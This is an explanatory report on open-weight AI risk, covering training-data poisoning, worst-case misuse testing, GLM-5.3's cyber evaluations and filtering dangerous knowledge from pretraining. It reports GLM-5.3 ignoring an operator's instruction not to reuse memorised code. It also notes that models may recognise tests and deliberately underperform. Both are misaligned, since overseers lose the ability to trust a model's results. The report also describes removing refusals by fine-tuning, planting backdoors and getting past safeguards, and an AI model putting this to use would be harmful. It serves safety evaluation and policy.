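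Withholding the training data makes it harder to find out whether somebody planted a behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents. The number needed hardly changed between a model of 600 million parameters and one of 13 billion, for which the documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An examiner with only the weights can test suspected trigger phrases but can't try every possible one. With the data, the examiner could also search for odd repeated phrases, but 250 documents are easy to miss among hundreds of millions, so finding nothing would not rule out a backdoor.

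When a developer publishes weights without training data, outsiders have difficulty checking whether it applied the filters it claims to have applied. LAION-5B is a public list of links to nearly six billion images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on part of it. LAION, the German non-profit that made the list, had run filters meant to catch illegal material. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries that he suspected led to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024. If the list had been private, the public would probably not have learned that the filters had failed. But the public list had pointed to those images for more than a year, which is a reason to let examiners search such data before anyone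 publishes it.

Even published data proves little unless the developer trained on it. Outsiders can rarely verify this, but they can for OPEN-1B, a small model whose training auditors can replay step by step.

### Rebuilding the missing recipe

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 with its weights and a paper on the method, but without the training data or training code. Hugging Face started Open R1 the same month to recreate the missing data and code. The project had three steps: copy the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, reproduce the reinforcement learning that taught the original to reason, and then run the full process from a base model to a finished one.

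The first step took four months. The team had R1 write out its reasoning on problems in mathematics, programming and science, kept 350,000 solutions that passed checks, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* compares the result with DeepSeek's own model of that size:

| Test | Open R1's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
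| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

That is very close, except on MATH-500. But the team got there by copying R1's answers, which it could do because DeepSeek had published R1. It didn't recover the data DeepSeek used to train R1. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's own tests. The Qwen model the team started from also came without its training data, so "fully open" describes only what Hugging Face added. In May 2026 the project's page still marked only the first step as complete.

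With Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ai2 got further on the second step by applying reinforcement learning directly to its own base model. It published the code and the training problems, after removing any problems that overlapped with the model's earlier training data. Researchers can now openly study how this kind of training works, though on Ai2's model rather than DeepSeek's.

The substitute took months and was nearly as good as the original for someone who wants the ability, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what DeepSeek did. Cheaper rebuilding will not change this. *Puro-2B* (2026) aims to train a model in the class of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on gaming graphics cards for under $5,090, but a rebuild at that price would still reveal nothing about Alibaba's data.

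### The dispute over "data information"

Under the Open Source AI Definition, a developer who can't share the training data can provide a detailed description of it instead, called "data information." People have argued about this rule since the definition was being drafted, and both sides have a good case.

Supporters of releasing weights without training data cite copyright. If the definition of open-source AI required releasing the full dataset, developers of open-source AI could not use the copyright exceptions that legislators wrote for AI training, while developers of closed models could. Restricting open-source developers to public-domain works would not solve this, because a work can be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. The participant who made this argument in the Open Source Initiative's forum gave the example of the early Mickey Mouse, which is now free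 to use in the United States but still protected in Germany.

They also argue that weights are what people need to change a model. Open-source licences often define source code as the preferred form for modifying a work. One software developer in the discussion said that retraining even a 7-billion-parameter model was far beyond his budget, so for him the preferred form was the weights. He feared that a stricter rule would exclude every good model and leave the label with no influence.

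Critics reply that people who only want to use and fine-tune a model don't need the label, because the weights work just as well without it. The label matters to people who want to understand the model, and they need the data. A useful test from Debian is whether the original author has an advantage because he holds something that others lack. The developer clearly has one here, since only the developer can take out a bad source and retrain, or look up where a false claim came from.

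Much depends on whether a skilled person can rebuild the dataset from its description. The copyright argument used the example of web text under version control, where anyone can fetch the same version later. But most web pages aren't kept that way. They change and disappear, and owners who allowed copying last year may refuse this year. A dataset rebuilt from a description may therefore differ from the original. A description would also have omitted the ZebraLogic error, because Ai2 didn't know about it.

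A model can therefore be called "open source" without anybody having been able to examine its data. For someone deciding whether to trust a model, Class I of the Model Openness Framework is a better guide to this than the label, because it requires the datasets to be released.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and open-source models get no exemption. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form:

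- The amount of text, in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more.
- The names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 per cent of the public data of their type.
- For pages that the provider collected itself, the crawlers, the dates and the top 10 per cent of internet domains by volume. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
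- Whether the provider used licensed data, and of what type, but not whose.
- Whether it trained on its users' data, and which services the data came from.
- The names of other companies' models that generated training data, which would include distillation.
- A general description of how it removed illegal content and respected copyright owners' refusals.

Providers don't have to list individual works or say in what proportions they mixed their sources. The middle range for text is so wide that it covers both Olmo 3, trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a thousandth as much. The Commission says it struck this balance to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the Commission weakened the requirement too much.

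The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the fully open Swiss model Apertus, scored 93 per cent for transparency, while Microsoft's document scored 33 per cent. Microsoft responded to a question about its data sources by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

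A good score means only that the provider filled in the template well. Bria AI scored 87 per cent for an image model trained on licensed data, but the template requires almost no information about such data.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. But the Office will not check whether a provider used any particular work.

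Even a perfect summary would leave all five of the data questions above open. A list of domains could show a website owner that a developer had used the site heavily, but an examiner would have to search the data itself to learn whether it contained test answers, private letters or a backdoor, or whether the filter worked.

### Whether withholding the data hinders misuse

Once the weights are public, withholding ordinary training data hinders misuse very little. Someone who downloads Qwen 3 32B to misuse it can run it as it is, or fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of their own data for about $27. They have little use for the trillions of tokens of web pages it was trained on, because retraining the model would cost millions of dollars and they already have it.

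A company or state that wants to build its own models would gain more, since a well-chosen dataset saves a lot of work. But Ai2 has already published 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the code used to prepare it, so another dataset of the same kind adds little.

The most concrete danger of publishing training data is that an attacker could alter it before future models are trained on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noticed that many public datasets are lists of links, and that some of the linked domains had expired. They calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on enough of these domains to control 0.01 per cent of the images in one well-known dataset, and served altered images to everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Publishing a fingerprint of each file lets people detect such changes, so the danger is a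 reason to publish these datasets carefully.

Once a developer has published the weights, misuse is a weak reason to withhold the training data, except for hazardous material, which a misuser can read without a model. The developer may well have good reasons involving copyright, privacy or trade secrets, but none of these prevents it from letting outside examiners search the data under supervision.

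## Testing weights for misuse before publishing them

A developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so it has to find out beforehand what people could do with them. Tests of a hosted product don't show this, because they measure the model together with the hosting service's safeguards, which aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

Worst-case testing before release imitates what a capable misuser would do with the weights. Testers leave out the safeguards a hosted service would add, train the model to stop refusing, train it further on the dangerous task, and give it tools such as a web browser. They then compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere.

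### Why a model that refuses well can still fail

Refusal scores are a poor measure of how easily a downloaded model can be misused. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting prompts designed to overcome its refusals. But people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards however well it resists such prompts, as CAISI's parent agency noted (NIST, 2026).

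In a framework written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues explain that safety training is the only safeguard that stays with published weights, and that a little further training often undoes it. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so honest users can do this by accident. The framework also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Testing only the released version is therefore likely to be more misleading for a large model than for a small one.

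Further training can also add abilities that testing the published weights would not reveal. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained from the same base, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench for building attacks.

A tester can measure how much protection a hosted service provides by running the same tasks with and without the provider's safeguards, as Concordia AI did with a DeepSeek model in November 2026. The difference between the two results is the protection that people avoid by downloading the weights.

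### Four levels of actor

How far the testers should go depends on who might get the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels, and the last column below gives a rough equivalent in testing for each.

| Actor | What they can do | A test that represents them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and other people's tools, without changing the weights | The model as published, and any altered versions in circulation |
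| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine with public tools | Modest further training |
| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and build a full system around the model | Extensive training, with tools and software for long tasks |
| Well-resourced actors | Work with expertise, private data, money and computing power like a developer's own | The developer's best effort to make the model dangerous |

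The levels aren't independent, so testing for each one separately isn't enough, and the last row matters even if no state is likely to attack. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the altered version, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how the team did it. If the work costs $100,000 and 10,000 people download the result for free, the work has cost $10 per user.

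A developer worried mainly about unskilled criminals should therefore still test the altered versions that a skilled team could make. Hardware limits how many people can run altered versions of the largest models themselves, and Tse and colleagues think the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That limit is weaker if someone hosts the altered model for others or if a small version is good enough.

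Under the framework, a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A company that hosts its model can screen customers and close accounts, so the model can be somewhat more capable before the risk becomes too high.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI published one of the first full tests of this kind in August 2025, with its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning.

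For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. In both cases the model learned to take a series of actions with tools, which is closer to real misuse than answering exam questions.

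OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3. The altered model did worse than o3, which was itself below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to estimate the marginal risk, and found that it might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public but didn't substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

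One of the biology results was closer than this summary suggests. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. This supports the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already public, but it also gives some reason for concern about the models that were already public.

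OpenAI's decision still looks reasonable, and gpt-oss adds even less today because much stronger open-weight models are available. But a developer with a stronger model can't reuse OpenAI's argument, which relied on a more capable closed model that was still below OpenAI's own danger level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that by June 2026 an open-weight model had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. By August, GLM-5.3 was being compared with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its capabilities.

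The second comparison, like any measure of marginal risk, gets easier to pass as others publish stronger models. A developer could show that its model added little risk beyond that of GLM-5.3 without showing that the model was safe.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights after about two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. Several groups have tested it on cyberattacks. In a wire report that month, Baptista and Chen gave the scores Z.ai announced, including comparisons with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Donweb, an Argentine web-hosting company, reported the figures from Anthropic's tests in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported the results of Irregular, an AI security firm, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3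 cheated its way to correct answers*.

| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Building working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-development tasks finished in 2 hours | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| Z.ai | The same, in 6 hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced an exploit | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
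| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Its best result for an open-weight model |

An exploit is a program or set of steps that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner didn't intend, such as reading private files. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the two success rates are 12 and 14 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, and the gap widened when both had four extra hours, in which GLM-5.3 finished another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66.

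In the Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested the model's safeguards. In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of this difference probably comes from how the companies release their models, because a company can put filters around a model it hosts, but people who download a model can run it without them. These results therefore don't show that Z.ai could have published equally well-protected weights by trying harder.

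Irregular tested GLM-5.3's weights exactly as Z.ai published them, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios, so some users wouldn't need to get past any refusals. In the three scenarios it completed, the model used an initial foothold to reach internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

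CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026), which agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores.

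There are also early reports that the prediction about skilled groups and ordinary users has come true. Le Fil IA (2026), a French AI news site, reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards are already circulating online. It also reports that in Anthropic's tests the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. AI writes Le Fil IA's articles and no human reviews them before publication, so these two claims need more support than the others.

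Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust open-weight ones. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese product. But Z.ai also has a reason to advertise a strong model, so both sides gain from a high estimate of GLM-5.3's ability. That makes the results from Irregular and the Japanese institute more important. The 64 to 100 per cent figure for the safeguards has less independent support, although it is consistent with Irregular's test, which recorded no refusals.

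### The reply from Nathan Lambert

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in a post on 6 October that the warnings were exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for more than a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. He also welcomed the chance to test predictions that current open-weight models would cause unprecedented harm.

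Epoch AI reports that some people have made a similar argument about closed models, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is weaker evidence about open weights, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's users and close their accounts.

Later in October there was a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his first post but said he was nervous about it. He accepted that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to make very expensive changes to how it works, and that some safety researchers had described this period reasonably. He also stressed that he isn't a cybersecurity expert.

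His best argument is that an exploit alone doesn't cause harm. The Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 let a malicious website take files from a visitor's computer. A criminal would still have to set up the site, attract victims who hadn't updated their browser, and find something worth stealing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reported in June that, according to researchers, many of the AI-made exploits they had seen in real use were still poor. But that was before GLM-5.3, and more capable models could also help with the other steps of an attack.

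Defenders also benefit from these abilities. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. With published weights, a hospital or bank can search its own code without sending it to another company.

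Low cost is another advantage for defenders. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reported in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that each real flaw cost $0.15 to find with GLM-5.3 and $1.04 with Claude Opus 4.8. Both models found only about 14 per cent of the flaws, but about 82 per cent of GLM-5.3's reports were correct, compared with 68 per cent for Opus, which saves programmers a lot of time on false alarms.

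Restricted access also helped defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Defenders might eventually have found these flaws with an open-weight model too, but attackers would have been searching at the same time. Even after a flaw is found, users remain exposed until someone writes a fix and they install it, which often takes longer than writing an exploit.

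### What a lack of reported attacks can show

Lambert's evidence counts against the most dramatic predictions, that publishing a model at the level of Mythos Preview would lead within weeks to widespread failures of power, banking or hospitals. Everyone would notice such failures, even if investigators couldn't name the model. Nobody had reported any by early October, so a collapse that fast now looks less likely.

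There is much less evidence about ordinary crime and spying, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it. If someone uses a hosted model for a break-in, the company can search its records for the conversation, but Z.ai has no such record when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine. The stolen files or the ransom note also rarely show which model, if any, the attacker used.

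How much we can infer from a lack of known cases depends heavily on how likely investigators are to identify a model's role in an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose an open-weight model helped with 100 serious attacks. If investigators had a 1 per cent chance of identifying the model's role in each, the chance that they would identify it in none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so finding no cases would be unsurprising. If they had a 5 per cent chance each time, it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and finding no cases would be good evidence that there hadn't been 100 such attacks.

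The same problem affects people who blame open-weight models for recent break-ins. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list incidents from a few weeks in autumn 2026, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies. They don't attribute any of these incidents to an open-weight model, and the attackers could have used an open model, a closed one or no AI.

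Better evidence would have to come from indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest tracking altered versions on public sites, sharing incident reports, and watching for abuse of similar hosted models, which may show what people are doing with downloaded ones. Researchers could also compare how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws before and after a major release. A sudden change would suggest that the release had an effect, though if closed models came out at about the same time, it would be hard to tell which release was responsible.

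### Faults that make the tests misleading

A worst-case test can understate the danger if the testers don't try hard enough. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests give only a lower limit on what a model can do, and that simulated attacks on its safeguards come closer to the upper limit. But even these attacks show only what one team achieved with its budget and methods. A better team, or the same team a year later, may get more out of the same weights. Under the framework, developers should therefore report wider uncertainty for open-weight models. The framework also warns that tests of safeguards can make them seem more durable than they are.

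Models can score misleadingly well on tests that use code they remember from training. Irregular hid flaws in copies of open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot the changes. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the code was in its training data. Such a score may be a poor guide to how well the model would do on a company's private software. Testers can reduce the problem by using code written after the model's training or never published, as CAISI does in some of its tests.

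Irregular then told the model not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly reproduced it anyway and got the right answers. A scoring program that checks only answers would have counted these runs as successes. The runs are also evidence of a different risk, that the model will ignore its operator's restrictions, so testers need to read what the model did as well as count its correct answers.

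Testers can also measure the wrong ability. Semgrep scored models on both how many real flaws they found and how many of their reports were correct. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8 per cent and the older GLM-5.2 scored 26.8 per cent. A developer that looked only at this test would have thought the new model slightly less worrying, although its ability to build attacks had more than doubled. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored higher than either, at 36.9 per cent, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it never reached the most severe outcome in a set of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off averaged 20. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

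On the laboratory questions in the gpt-oss study, several models scored close together and near the estimate for human experts, so the test could show little about which was more capable. Good answers also don't prove that someone could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help. Trials in which people attempt practical tasks with and without a model come closer to measuring this, but they are slow and expensive.

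Zhang adds that developers often don't specify the attacker they have in mind. A trial with students might show that a model gives beginners little help, but a state laboratory could still use it to save months. If the developer reports only that the model gave "no significant uplift", readers can't tell which kind of attacker the test covered. The report should give the attacker's assumed skill, budget and time, and how much further training the testers gave the model.

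Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a model may appear safer or less capable than it would be in use. Training a model not to refuse doesn't necessarily solve this, because it could still answer and perform below its ability.

For all these reasons, a worrying result is usually more informative than a reassuring one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that available tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but can't prove it safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model and can tighten its safeguards if worse evidence appears. Z.ai can't do this for the copies of GLM-5.3 that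 people have already downloaded.

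## Removing dangerous knowledge before weights are published

A developer can publish all of a model's weights and still withhold certain dangerous knowledge by removing it from the training data. For example, it can remove texts about making a virus spread more easily and train the model on the rest. Someone who strips out the published model's refusals should then get a model that no longer declines dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfill them.

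### How a developer filters the data

The developer has to define the hazardous material, find it among hundreds of millions of documents and train a model without it. The developer then measures how much the filtering reduced the model's hazardous knowledge and what else it removed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

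The team compared several classifiers, programs that score each document for harmfulness. It removed every document above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest. For comparison, it trained a second model of the same size on the same number of unfiltered documents. It then tested both models on ordinary abilities and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons.

The model's score on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its 8.7 points above chance. Its scores on ordinary tests didn't fall significantly. The effect is modest, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. A stricter threshold would have removed more, mostly ordinary chemistry and biology.

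A developer has to train a model to find out whether a filter works. For example, a large language model with written instructions was the best classifier on the team's artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter.

### Removing knowledge after training

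It would be cheaper to train one model on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove that knowledge, but "unlearning" methods try to erase it. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity.

These methods have performed poorly when tested by other researchers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Other researchers later found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when people other than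 their inventors attack them. The inventors often report resistance to thousands of training examples.

A likely reason is that training at this late stage changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself, so a little further training can bring the knowledge back. If the model was never trained on the material, an attacker has to train the model on it from the beginning.

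### The Deep Ignorance study

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material.

The filter had two stages. The first was a simple search of all the training data for key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a small classifier, to separate those about the hazardous subject from those that only shared its vocabulary.

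The team tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final stage. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier in the final stage. There the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the word search had caught, so the weak filter removed only 4.96 per cent.

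The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. Training one of these models would cost about $32,000 by the usual rule of thumb, so filtering was a noticeable expense at this size. Filtering the same text for a much larger model would cost no more.

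To measure the missing knowledge, the team had to repair the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, because anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent. It dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. The team found no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

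The two approaches failed in different ways when the team attacked them:

| Attack | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen solved examples in the prompt | Resists partly | Resists better |
| Further training on harmless text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Further training on hazardous text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| A passage that contains the answer | Answers well | Resists |
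| Hazardous training and such a passage together | Fails | Fails |

The 10,000 steps covered about 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times what the methods applied after training could withstand, but only about 0.06 per cent of the text the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small amount in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. Casper and colleagues add that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

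The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, which may be the larger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain fairly harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Nobody knows how much this cost would deter a serious group. One person who succeeds can also share the result with everyone else, as Tse and colleagues point out about altered models in general.

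The study is also a limited guide to stronger models. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP biology questions right, so even that model was weak for its size. The tests measured factual recall, which is only a small part of what an attacker would need.

### What later studies found

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If a news report about a war contains one sentence on treating a wound, a token filter can hide only that sentence, while a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report.

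The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they also did slightly worse in biology.

The same experiments make Deep Ignorance's advantage over unlearning look less certain. In the largest model, recovering the medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after a standard unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. The two studies used different unlearning methods and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer shouldn't assume that filtering documents always gives a tenfold improvement.

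Casper and colleagues report a clearer failure, where OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They also cite work in which filtering out a narrow scientific topic gave less lasting protection than filtering out a whole field. It is hard to say why some filters fail, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to find it.

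"Filtering" in a safety report may mean removing something other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a safety filter that removes personal data and sexual content from a language model's training text. The developers leave detection tailored to individual harms to future versions.

### Biological models trained without certain viruses

Developers of specialised biological models have already used this method in public releases. These models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so a developer can exclude a class of organisms by its database label.

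Arc Institute, an American non-profit, trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence. *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that the team left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), this made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks.

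ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. The developers' *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which covers the open version, reports that they removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The open model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere.

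Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that excluding dangerous data from pretraining weakens a model selectively but isn't a durable safeguard by itself. They suggested also controlling access to the models or the data. They measured prediction performance, and no accepted test yet connects it to the ability to cause harm.

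### What filtering can't remove

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. In Deep Ignorance, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included the summary of a relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this adds little danger when the information is easy to find, since a person with a search engine could find it too. This argument may understate the danger, because experts search better than beginners, and a capable model might also be better at combining what it finds. Casper and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether large models trained without knowledge of a subject search less well than large models with that knowledge.

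Filters also remove useful science. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same paper on how a virus enters cells, and a model trained without it is less useful to both. A narrower filter keeps more of this research but misses more of the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes anything remotely suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text.

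Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is that a precise laboratory fact appears in few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

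Removing dangerous knowledge may be even harder in cybersecurity. A developer could remove every published exploit from the training data, but a model that understands programs well might work out a new one from the code. The same skill lets it find and repair flaws. GLM-5.3's gains at building attacks came entirely from further training, so leaving material out of the earlier data might not have prevented much. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence as an open question.

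*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results, since the researchers did manage to isolate cybersecurity text. But that text came from research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

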